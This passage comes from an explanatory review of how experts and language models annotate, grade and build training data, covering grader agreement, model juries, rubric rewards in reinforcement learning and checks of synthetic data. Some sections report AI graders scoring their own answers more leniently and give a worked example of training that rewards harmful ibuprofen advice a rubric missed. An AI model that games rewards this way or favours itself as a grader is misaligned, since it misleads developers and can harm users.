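| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. The AI ideas ended with slightly lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance.

One AI-generated idea included a plan to have native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, and a first-round reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher carrying out the project replaced the native speakers with an automated grader to save time and money, and a second-round reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers replaced planned human evaluations this way for six AI-generated ideas, but excluding those ideas from the analysis didn't change the overall result.

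The first scores also barely predicted the second. For the overall score, the correlation was −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.16 among human ones. For excitement among AI ideas it was −0.32, so the ideas that excited the first reviewers more tended, if anything, to excite the second reviewers less. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones. And if the first scores had a reliability of 0.415, they could not be expected to correlate above √0.415, or 0.64, with anything, however good the reviewers' underlying judgement. The experiment could therefore have missed a modest ability to recognise promising ideas.

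### Poor measurement or real differences of opinion

Low agreement can mean that the experts measured something badly, or that competent people value different things in the same work. The table compares agreement on four kinds of judgement, with rough figures for the agreement expected by chance.

| What experts judged | Agreement between experts | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Factual criteria in *MKA* | 99.8% | 58% |
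| General criteria for medical answers in HealthBench | About 78% | 65% |
| The better of two pieces of professional work in GDPval | 71% | 50% to 56% |
| The top or bottom quarter of research ideas | 56% | 50% |

*MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, uses the same agreement formula as GDPval. Its experts judged whether the work met criteria such as a correct calculated value or a required field, and all three raters agreed on 99.7% of them. Professionals can evidently check AI-written work very consistently, so the lower figures in the other rows can't all be due to carelessness.

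Much of the difference comes from the questions experts are asked. An accountant can check whether a total is right without considering the client's preferences, but has to weigh accuracy against clarity and presentation to decide which of two reports is better. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), people who had graded in business schools each wrote their own rubric before marking the same AI answers. They often gave the same answer different partial credit. Different standards would produce this disagreement even if each grader applied their own perfectly.

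A developer could raise agreement by replacing every such question with factual criteria. That would be an improvement for a tax calculation, but a sales presentation might then score well for including every required slide, even if no customer would sit through it.

HealthBench gives more support to poor measurement as the explanation than to differences in medical opinion. Physicians disagreed more when context was missing, but not when the uncertainty was irreducible, which is where differing medical opinions should have divided them. A physician who has to guess whether a patient is pregnant may fail an answer that a colleague passes, although the two would agree if they knew. But missing context accounts for only a small part of the disagreement, and physicians may also differ over matters other than medical facts, such as how much to tell an anxious patient.

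For research ideas, the main problem seems to be that reviewers can't know whether a method works before anybody has tried it. One reviewer wrote of an AI-generated idea, "This is pretty hard to predict." Two reviewers can guess differently even if they have the same standards and both read the proposal carefully. Carrying out the idea provides the missing evidence, but it takes about 100 hours per project.

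Having the same experts grade the same work twice would help to distinguish inconsistent grading from differing standards. A physician who reverses a verdict on the same answer a month later is inconsistent, while one who repeats the verdict but still disagrees with a colleague probably has a different standard. Borgohain and Mariathas consider this the most important next step for HealthBench. They estimate that if physicians are as inconsistent as pathologists rereading atypia slides, 30% to 40% of the leftover variation could come from this inconsistency, known as occasion noise, which no improvement to the rubrics would remove.

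## Can language models replace expert annotators and graders?

Experts needed over an hour for each GDPval comparison, so developers have good reason to want a language model to do this instead. Models already label source material, such as contract clauses, and grade other models' writing. A model can be better at one task than the other. A grader often has a reference answer or a rubric, which an annotator lacks, but it may be judging text very similar to its own.

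### Labelling financial, legal and biomedical texts

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on five datasets that experts had labelled, giving them the written guidelines and 200 items from each. The table shows how often the models chose the experts' label. Two of the models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reason at length before answering.

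| What the models labelled | Possible labels | Best of the four other models | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two names in a financial document | 22 | 67.5% | 71.5% | 73.0% |
| Whether a sentence points to tighter or looser monetary policy | 3 | 71.5% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| Type of clause in a contract | 32 | 86.5% | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Function of a passage in a legal decision | 7 | 47.0% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
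| Role of a passage in a COVID-19 abstract | 5 | 79.5% | 82.0% | 84.5% |

Extra reasoning did little to improve accuracy. Neither reasoning model was significantly better than the best direct answers on any task, though with 200 items per task, each figure has a margin of error of 5 to 7 points. Telling the other four models to think step by step lowered their average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the models misread the specialised guidelines, in which case more thinking would build on the misreading.

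The 47% for legal decisions is hard to interpret because the experts settled their labels by consensus, and nobody measured how often one lawyer working alone would have matched them. If the seven categories overlap, a lawyer might not have done much better. The models also saw no labelled examples, and all six date from early 2025 or before, so current models probably do better.

Tseng and colleagues then had models discuss their labels. Three models labelled each item and gave their reasons. If they disagreed, each read the others' labels and reasons and labelled the item again, for up to two rounds, after which the majority label was used. This raised accuracy on all five datasets and worked better than a simple vote on the initial labels. But the final label was sometimes wrong even when one of the three models had started with the right one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label,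 even when the others were right, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs more readily but sometimes abandoned a correct label.

By the last round, the models agreed almost perfectly on every dataset, including the legal decisions, where no model working alone had reached 48% accuracy. These labels would have looked excellent to anyone who checked only the agreement.

### Grading short medical answers

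Philipp and colleagues compared automated graders with physicians on MedQADE, a set of 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state exam. Each flashcard is a sentence with one missing term. Five models filled in the missing term for every question, producing 19,000 answers. For 80% of the questions, no model reproduced the reference answer word for word, so a grader usually had to decide whether a different wording was medically correct.

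Ten physicians marked answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge. All ten graded the same 200 questions. Two physicians graded each of the other 3,600 questions, and another graded those without a majority. On the shared questions, pairs of physicians gave the same verdict 84% of the time on average, with a mean kappa of 0.612. They agreed much less on how difficult the questions were, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.208.

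Nine models then graded all the answers under the same guidelines. To get a fair human baseline for the models' agreement with the physicians' majority verdict, Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine. The average kappa was 0.709. The 0.612 between pairs of physicians would be too low a baseline, because a majority vote cancels some individual errors and almost any competent grader will therefore agree with the majority more often than with a single physician.

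The best automated grader, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the majority of all ten. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.619 to 0.754, so it may be about as good as a physician or clearly worse. GPT-5.4 Mini came next with 0.616, and the small model Gemma 3 4B was last with 0.327. Combining the votes of five models gave 0.695, almost the same as Gemini 3 Flash alone.

This is a good result, but the grading task was fairly easy because the answers were single terms and the reference answer was provided. Long answers require much more judgment. However, the models ran at their lowest reasoning settings and might have done better at higher ones.

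### Leniency towards a model's own answers, and failure to abstain

Five of the nine graders had also written the answers being graded. Philipp and colleagues compared each one's verdicts on its own answers with those of graders from other model families on the same answers. Four of the five accepted their own answers more often than the outside graders did, by 8 to 16 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B accepted its own 4 points less often. Graders were also more lenient towards a related model in five of six comparisons, by 4 to 12 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash was only 9 points more accurate than GPT-5 Nano by the physicians' verdicts, so biases of this size could reverse a ranking.

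Some of this may not be favouritism. The analysis did not adjust for how lenient each grader was with others' answers, and a grader that was lenient with everyone would show the same pattern. A model that gets a fact wrong in its answer may also accept the same error when grading. Removing the author's name would not prevent that, but using a grader from another model family might.

Language models used as graders almost never abstained from judging an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two models whose grades were closest to the physicians', never abstained. It's reasonable for models to abstain less often, because eight of the ten physicians worked in neurology departments, while the models were trained on text about every specialty. But Gemini 3 Flash differed from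 the physicians' majority on about 12% of the answers, and without abstentions a developer can't tell which ones to send to a physician.

### Juries of several models

Some developers average the scores of several models, known as a jury, in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) used a jury for MedHELM, a collection of 35 medical tests. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each scored answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The jury's agreement with clinicians (ICC = 0.47) was slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other (ICC = 0.43), and the researchers concluded that the jury was a valid substitute for clinicians.

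That conclusion is based on 56 answers, and the 95% interval for the jury was 0.10 to 0.69. On the 31 clinical notes, the jury did worse than the clinicians (0.31 against 0.46). BERTScore, a program that only measures how similar a text is in meaning to a reference text, reached 0.44 overall, which is also above the clinicians' 0.43. The comparison also favoured the jury, because its 0.47 is agreement with the clinicians' average score, while the clinicians' 0.43 is agreement between one clinician and another.

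In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) had a jury of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 score 3,334 diagnoses of patients in South African public hospitals. Panels of two specialists first diagnosed 300 cases, and the jury received their diagnoses as ground truth. The panels also scored 330 of the 3,334 diagnoses, and other panels rescored 30 of those. The jury can therefore be compared with experts on at most 330 diagnoses.

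The jury ranked the diagnoses more like the original panels than the rescoring panels did, but its scores were consistently lower. Rouillard and colleagues corrected this by fitting a curve that converts each model's score into the score the panels typically gave, without reversing the order of any two scores. With that correction, the jury matched or beat the rescoring panels on every measure. The researchers found no favouritism, as models scored diagnoses from their own company's models at most 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale. Unlike the MedQADE analysis, their analysis accounted for how strict each grader was overall.

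They also counted severe errors, where the original panel judged a diagnosis dangerous but another grader scored it at least three points safer. The jury made such an error on 4.2% of the dangerous diagnoses, and the rescoring panels on 16.7%. The human figure is very uncertain because the panels rescored only 30 diagnoses, so it represents at most five errors.

The jury's percentages imply that about 95 diagnoses were dangerous. The three models' individual error rates were 3.2%, 5.3% and 7.4%. If their errors had been independent, two or more models would have made the same severe error in less than one of those 95 cases, but this happened in five. The jury was therefore no safer than o3 alone. Some of these disagreements with the original panel were not model errors. In one case, the panel had overlooked a tuberculosis diagnosis, and in another it had considered the patient's age, which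 the jury was not given.

### Equal agreement with different strictness

A language model can agree with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other and still give very different scores. *ClinConsensus* (2026), by Zheng, Li and colleagues at Alibaba, introduced a test of 2,500 medical cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each. Two groups of physicians applied the criteria to answers by 11 models, with each group making the same 82,500 decisions. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro F1, averaged 0.77. GPT-5.1 scored 0.76 against the physicians, so by that measure it was nearly interchangeable with one.

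But GPT-5.1 marked only 37% of the criteria as met, compared with 51% and 54% for the two groups. This difference matters a lot to a hospital that sets a pass mark from physicians' scores, but little to a developer who only wants to rank models, as long as the developer uses one grader that is equally strict with each model.

Zheng and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' decisions. Its macro F1 rose from 0.78 to 0.83, higher than the score between the two groups of physicians. A model trained on many physicians' verdicts learns the typical verdict, which a physician will match more often than any one colleague's. The model can therefore score higher without being a better judge than the physicians. The training and test answers also appear to come from the same 250 cases, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle new criteria.

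### Where automated graders did poorly

*Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that answers pregnant women's questions in India. Gemini Pro graded the chatbot's answers, and three medical experts graded 59 of them. Weighted kappa between Gemini Pro and the experts was 0.31 for correctness and 0.05 for quality of communication. The experts' agreement with each other was also low, at 0.45 and 0.14.

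The grader's correctness scores were nevertheless only 0.29 points from the experts' average on a three-point scale. But most of the answers were good, so a grader that gave nearly all of them the top mark would have come close too.

An early version of the grader agreed with the experts only 68% of the time. It marked the chatbot down for saying it didn't know something, rewarded fluent but unsupported claims, and treated Indian guidelines as mistakes. Agreement improved when Jha and colleagues gave the grader the guideline passages the chatbot had used and asked whether those passages supported the answer.

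Missing information is particularly hard for automated graders to detect. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to pick out answers that omitted something a patient needed to know to stay safe. On 540 answers that clinicians had checked for omissions, the models had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.56. AUC is the chance that a grader rates a random complete answer above a random incomplete one, and guessing gives 0.5. Clinicians would still have had to read about 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

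Even when a model and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. A clinician objected that one answer didn't warn a pregnant patient about weights that could fall on her abdomen. The model rated the same answer incomplete because it didn't mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia. The matching verdicts would count as agreement, but a developer who relied on the model's explanation would not have added the warning the clinician wanted.

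### Does matching human agreement mean matching human accuracy?

Researchers often infer that a model is as good as an expert because it agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other. GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time. Suppose that one product in each pair really is better, that nobody calls a tie, and that each expert is right with probability a, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

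a² + (1 − a)² = 0.71

This gives a = (1 + √0.42) / 2, or about 0.82. A perfect grader would agree with an expert whenever the expert was right, so it would reach 82% agreement, not 71%. A grader that reaches 71% is right about 82% of the time, as often as one expert, and gets nearly one comparison in five wrong. OpenAI's automated grader, which reached 66%, would be right about 75% of the time.

The inference therefore works if experts make errors independently, but not if they make the same ones. Suppose a polished layout hides a wrong calculation in 15% of the pairs, and every expert prefers the wrong product in those pairs. For overall agreement to stay at 71%, each expert must be right on about 78% of the other pairs, or 66% of all pairs.

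| Grader | Share of pairs judged correctly | Agreement with one expert |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors: another expert | 82% | 71% |
| Independent errors: a perfect grader | 100% | 82% |
| Shared errors on 15% of pairs: another expert | 66% | 71% |
| Shared errors on 15% of pairs: a grader that makes only those errors | 85% | 81% |
| Shared errors on 15% of pairs: a perfect grader | 100% | 66% |

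When experts share errors, a perfect grader agrees with them less than they agree with each other, and a grader that makes the same errors on the same layouts appears much better than the perfect one. A grader that agrees with the experts 66% of the time could be right 75% of the time or always right. Adding more experts of the same kind can't show which is true. That requires evidence independent of their opinions, such as the scans that revealed the retinal specialists' errors.

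### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items they have labelled. With three physicians grading 100 answers, it works as follows.

1. Leave out one physician. For each answer, calculate how many of the remaining physicians agree with the one left out, and how many agree with the model.
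2. Calculate the share of answers on which the model does at least as well as the physician, and the share on which the physician does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the physician's share, because the model is cheaper. Then use a paired t-test to check whether the model's share is significantly higher than what remains.
4. Repeat this for each physician, with a stricter threshold for significance because there are several tests.
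5. Accept the model if it wins against at least half of the physicians.

Suppose the physician does better on 8 answers, the model does better on 7, and they tie on 85. The model's share is 92% and the physician's is 93%. With an allowance of ε = 0.1, the model only has to beat 83%, which it does significantly (t = −2.3, p ≈ 0.01). If the other two comparisons turn out the same way, the model passes. Without the allowance, it would fail all three. A report that a model passed therefore means little unless it also gives ε.

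This method improves on comparing kappas because it measures the model and the physician against the same colleagues and gives a yes-or-no answer that accounts for sample size. In Calderon and colleagues' own trials, models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 passed on eight of ten datasets.

But the standard is still the other annotators' opinion, so a model that shares their misconceptions has an advantage. The test also gives every answer equal weight. If three of the 100 answers were dangerous, they could all be among the eight on which the physician did better, and the model would still pass.

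### What a validation needs to cover

Developers should validate an automated grader on each criterion separately. The maternal health chatbot's grader was of some use for correctness and almost none for communication, a difference that a single average would have hidden. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI-written second opinions, calibrated its grader one criterion at a time on 110 physician-rated cases and kept 190 other cases for the evaluation itself. Validation should compare average scores as well as agreement, since GPT-5.1 was strict on ClinConsensus and its F1 didn't reflect this. Developers can correct a constant bias like this with a modest number of expert labels.

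The answers used to validate a grader should come from the models it will judge. In ClinConsensus, the physicians' macro F1 ranged from 0.71 on answers by Kimi K2.5 to 0.84 on those by DeepSeek V3.2, so even the human standard depends on which model's answers are sampled. In MedQADE, fewer than 20% of the answers by the two smallest models were correct, and a grader that can reject their wrong answers may still struggle with a strong model's subtler mistakes. A validation from last year may therefore be a poor guide to how well a grader judges this year's models.

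Testing whether a grader catches rare, dangerous errors requires a separate sample of them. The experts found no serious safety problem in the 59 maternal health answers they graded, so those answers can't show whether the grader would have noticed one. To be 95% confident that a grader misses fewer than 5% of dangerous answers, a developer would need to test it on 59 dangerous answers and find that it caught every one. If 2% of answers are dangerous, a random sample would have to contain about 2,950 answers to include that many. It is cheaper to have physicians collect known failures or insert dangerous mistakes into good answers, although inserted mistakes may be easier to spot than the ones models make themselves.

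## How do experts contribute to training data and synthetic data?

Developers also use automated graders during training, and the graders' scores determine which answers a model learns to give. An expert often writes the rubric for those scores and may also write the request and an ideal answer. Experts can't write enough examples for every purpose, so developers also use models to generate synthetic data and ask experts to check some of it.

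### Requests, ideal answers and rubrics

*You Could Be Next*, a feature by The Verge and New York Magazine (published in Chinese by 凤凰网, 2026, as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*), describes this work at Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. On one project, several hundred contractors wrote requests that a chatbot's users might make. For each request, they wrote an ideal answer and a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. On some projects, contractors write "stumpers", requests that current models fail. A developer that has little data on a subject can also direct experts to it, as Thomson Reuters did for the model described in *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026).

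Scale AI followed similar steps for Professional Reasoning Bench, a set of 1,100 legal and financial tasks. The benchmark is a test, but its rubrics have the same form as those used in training. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 182 professionals wrote the tasks and 19,356 criteria. Each criterion had to cover a single point that most readers would judge the same way. For each one, the expert chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a weight between −10 and 10. A second expert reviewed and edited the work.

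At the end, independent experts checked each criterion and judged 93.9% of them valid. Rubrics have 17.6 criteria on average, so if the rejected ones were spread at random, only about a third of rubrics would have none (0.939^17.6 = 0.33). Checking criteria one by one also doesn't reveal what a rubric leaves out.

### Scoring an answer

Suppose a vet writes a request in the voice of the owner of a 10 kg dog that ate 100 g of dark chocolate an hour ago and seems fine. The vet's rubric might look like this.

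| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the owner to phone a vet or poison line now | 8 |
| Explains that symptoms can take hours to appear | 5 |
| Lists warning signs, such as vomiting and tremors | 4 |
| Tells the owner to have the dog's weight and the wrapper ready | 3 |
| Advises waiting to see whether the dog becomes ill | −9 |
| Recommends salt water to make the dog vomit | −8 |

One answer tells the owner to phone a vet, explains the delay and lists the warning signs, but also recommends salt water, which can poison a dog. It gets 8 + 5 + 4 − 8 = 9 of 20 possible points, or 0.45.

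### How the score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earned high rewards. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) explains that rubrics extend the method to tasks that a program cannot check.

A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same request several times and compares the results. An answer with reward r has the advantage

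A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Here are four answers to the dog's owner.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Phone a vet, delay and warning signs, but also salt water | 0.45 | −0.61 |
| Phone a vet and warning signs only | 0.60 | 0 |
| Warning signs and wrapper, with no advice to phone | 0.35 | −1.01 |
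| Everything the rubric asks for, plus ibuprofen for the dog's stomach ache | 1.00 | +1.62 |

Ibuprofen is poisonous to dogs, but the vet didn't think to forbid it, so the fourth answer gets full marks. Training then pushes the model towards that answer more strongly than towards any other answer. The vet can add a criterion about ibuprofen, but there will be other bad advice that nobody anticipated.

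A rubric can also fail to measure how pleasant or quick an answer is to use. On Professional Reasoning Bench's financial tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 with much shorter answers. A client would probably prefer the shorter answers, but training a model on the score alone would not reward brevity.

Rubrics have a technical benefit over pass-or-fail grading. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that request. When a model succeeds 10% of the time, all eight answers in a group will fail in 0.9⁸ = 43% of cases. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) tackled this problem at the investment company Vanguard in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They had experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades,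 then turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria.

The rubric, combined with a graded measure of the search results, produced differing rewards in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% under pass-or-fail scoring. Search performance improved by up to 6%. That gain can't be attributed entirely to the experts, because the measure of search results had also become finer.

Bansal and colleagues also penalised the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, so that it wouldn't produce garbled text that happened to satisfy the rubric. That penalty would do little to prevent fluent but harmful advice, such as giving a dog ibuprofen. A rising score also doesn't show that the answers are getting better. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model's score on expert-curated criteria rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the training requests, then declined. A developer could check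 whether such a gain is real by having experts read some of the high-scoring answers without consulting the rubric.

### Expert-written against model-written rubrics

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, using 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing. In the versions that used rubrics, the automated grader read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10 instead of adding up points.

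| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Experts' answers, which it imitated | 20.4% |
| Ratings from 1 to 10, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Ratings from 1 to 10 by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

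The model-written rubrics did as well as the physicians' rubrics, even though the test itself used rubrics written by physicians. The difference of 1.1 points is too small to show that the model-written rubrics were better. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial, because the model that wrote the rubrics did worse without reference answers. But in a related comparison, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%, so a stronger model may need less help.

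GPT-4o mini provided the rewards in training and also graded the test. Part of the gain could come from learning to write answers that this grader scores highly, which would also put the model that only imitated experts at a disadvantage. A model that imitates experts may also pick up the omissions that lowered the scores of physicians' own answers on HealthBench.

Later work has improved model-written rubrics but hasn't settled how they compare with experts'. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics written by models without examples shared little wording with human ones and matched them only moderately in meaning. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had a model refine its rubrics based on which criteria example answers passed. Training on the refined rubrics led to a HealthBench score 4.5% better than training on rubrics from the strongest rival method, but those were also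 model-written.

Experts should still read model-written rubrics, as an example from Gunjal and colleagues shows. A chemistry question asks how "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. The model-written rubric awards 4 points for explaining what immulcifiers do. A chemist would have corrected the question, but training on this rubric rewards a model for treating the word as a real term.

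Experts may also be better at writing negative criteria. The trained model scored 37.2% whether or not the model-written rubrics included them. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models struggle to predict which mistakes will be common or serious, a prediction that often requires experience in the field.

### Seeding and checking synthetic data

Developers often generate synthetic data from a few real examples and some rules. *Linguistic Fidelity and Classification Performance of Large Language Models* gives a prompt for producing notes on cleft lip operations. The prompt contains three real, anonymised notes, forbids invented names and dates, and requires the side of the body, the technique and the type of graft to stay consistent.

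Experts can improve the prompts for synthetic data before anyone generates it in bulk. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a test of whether models can assess compliance with the EU's AI Act, early prompts produced violations that were far too obvious. Legal experts helped revise the prompts until the violations became plausible, and later scored the finished samples.

The share of synthetic items that experts reject varies widely. In *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro wrote questions about German law whose answers depend on the date. In one, a tenant emails an objection to an eviction in February 2025, and the objection is valid only because the law had stopped requiring a signed letter that January. Legal experts accepted 312 of 697 questions for a test set and rejected the other 55%. The surgeon who reviewed the synthetic notes in *Natural Language Processing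 for Automated Classification of Cleft and Craniofacial Procedures* found all of them satisfactory, but complained that they were wordy and too alike. Rejecting individual notes can't fix a lack of variety, because each one may be fine by itself.

*Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (Sun, Teichman and colleagues, 2025) examined synthetic data and its effect on a model trained with it. GPT-4 wrote chest X-ray reports in pairs, one correct and one with a deliberate mistake. A radiologist and a trainee checked 198 of the faulty reports and confirmed the intended type of mistake in 159, so about 20% had the wrong label. GPT-4 successfully swapped left and right in 63 of 66 reports, but reversed a finding in only 30 of 48. In most of those failures, the report's conclusion left the finding out instead of contradicting it.

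Training on these reports and on real ones into which GPT-4 had inserted mistakes raised Llama 3 70B's macro F1 from 0.538 to 0.780. Sun and colleagues then ran the trained model and GPT-4 on 55,339 real reports, and both models flagged the same type of error in 606. Two radiologists read 200 of those. Both confirmed the error in 99 reports, and only one confirmed it in another 64.

On the test data, by contrast, about 88% of the trained model's flags had been correct. Part of the drop occurs because half of the test reports contained a mistake, while far fewer real reports do. When mistakes are rarer, a larger share of flags is wrong, which is also why many atypia diagnoses in ordinary biopsies are doubtful. Real mistakes may also be subtler than the ones GPT-4 generated.

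Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (Liu, Soni and Nguyen, 2026) tested three small models on rewriting real hospital notes. When Llama 3.1 8B rewrote long notes, the originals supported 90% of the facts in its versions, but its versions kept only 31% of the facts in the originals. Rewriting the notes in short pieces raised the share of facts kept to 79% and lowered the share supported to 87%. A physician reading only the synthetic note could easily miss the lost details, so checking it properly requires the original as well.

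One of the researchers, who has a background in medical informatics, also sorted the false statements by type. The most common error was misinterpreting the clinical context. Other errors included confusing past and present conditions, mistaking blood pressure for breathing rate, and inventing names and dates.

Models trained and tested on synthetic notes predicted deaths in hospital about as well as models that used real notes. They were worse at assigning diagnostic codes, where small details matter, and their F1 scores were 4% to 10% lower. But adding synthetic notes to real ones helped with rare codes.

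### What a sample can guarantee

Experts can read only a small part of a large dataset. *SteuerLLM* (2026) describes 485,092 synthetic questions and answers about German tax law, left after automatic cleaning of 605,717. If an expert checks n items chosen at random and finds no errors, the highest error rate p still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 100, p is 2.95%, and in general it is roughly 3/n. Even if a sample of 100 items had no errors, the tax dataset could therefore still contain about 14,000 faulty items. To lower the limit to 0.1%, an expert would have to check about 3,000 items without finding an error. The limit hardly depends on the size of the dataset, as long as the sample is a small part of it.

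If the sample does contain errors, the upper limit on the true error rate is higher. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (2025), three lawyers checked 100 synthetic training items and rated fewer than 4% as low quality. If they gave three items that rating, the true rate could be as high as 7.6%.

These limits hold only if experts notice every error. If they notice only 60%, a dataset could still have an error rate as high as about 5% when they find no errors in a sample of 100. The limits also apply to the dataset as a whole. A sample of 100 would include only about two questions on a topic that makes up 2% of the dataset, so an expert who cares about that topic needs to sample it separately.

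Removing the errors found in a sample barely improves the rest of the data. If five of 100 sampled tax questions are wrong, deleting them leaves the other 484,992 with the same problem. It is more useful to find the cause of the errors, change the prompt or the filter, and check a fresh sample.

Automatic filters can examine every item. *A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR* (2026) reports one that accepted the synthetic notes for 1,357 hospital encounters and discarded those for 128. Experts could review samples from both groups to estimate how many bad notes such a filter accepts and how many good ones it discards.

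### When experts use AI to do the work

Data companies forbid their experts to use AI, but some use it anyway. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several contractors who helped to train OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using it. In the feature about Mercor, a retail specialist had to write requests that a chatbot would fail to answer correctly, and her time limit fell from eight hours to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so that they would get it wrong. Then she asked another chatbot whether the new request sounded AI-generated.

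Nobody knows how common this is. A developer who unknowingly buys a chatbot's opinion as an expert's may be training a model on its own mistakes. Model-written rubrics did well on HealthBench, but Gunjal and colleagues knew which rubrics came from a model and could compare them with the physicians', which this developer can't do.

Secret AI use also undermines the review. Suppose an expert gets 10% of criteria wrong, and a reviewer working independently catches four in five of those errors and makes no false objections. The two agree on 92% of criteria, and 2% are still wrong after the review. If both rely on the same chatbot, which also gets 10% wrong, they agree on every criterion and 10% are still wrong after the review. The second set looks better to the developer because agreement is higher, even though it has more errors.

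Developers could test for this by including some requests that popular chatbots are known to get wrong in a particular way. An expert might make the same mistake unaided, so a single match is weak evidence, but a contractor who repeats the chatbots' mistakes on many requests is probably copying their answers.

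## How do experts check ontologies?

A faulty item in a synthetic dataset is one bad example among thousands. A faulty entry in an ontology can do more damage, because programs combine the entries to reach new conclusions. Take a medical ontology with these three entries:

- Type 1 diabetes is a kind of diabetes.
- Diabetes is a kind of endocrine disorder.
- Diabetes is a kind of disorder of the abdomen.

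Each entry links two classes, which are groups of things such as all cases of diabetes. "Is a kind of" means that every member of the first class also belongs to the second, so a program can chain entries together. The third entry is false. A program that chains it with the first will classify type 1 diabetes as an abdominal disorder, and a researcher who searches hospital records for patients with abdominal disorders will also get everyone with diabetes.

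Mortensen, Telis and colleagues (2016), in *Is the crowd better as an assistant or a replacement*, cite this as a real error in SNOMED CT, an ontology that hospitals use to record diagnoses and procedures. According to Lee, Minshall and Lau (2026), in *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*, more than 80 countries use SNOMED CT, and it has over 378,000 concepts and 1.33 million relationships.

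Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, measured how wrong and missing relations in SNOMED CT affect searches of about 7 million US patients' records. SNOMED CT classed every tear in the wall of a brain artery as a kind of aneurysm. A search for that type of aneurysm returned 345 patients, but would have returned only 5 without the wrong relation. Osteoarthritis of the knee was not listed under arthritis of the knee, so a search for arthritis of the knee found 47,552 patients instead of 660,907. Searches for broader categories were much less affected. Together, the search for arthritis of the knee and the searches for all the categories above it still found 97% of the patients they should have.

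### What software can check

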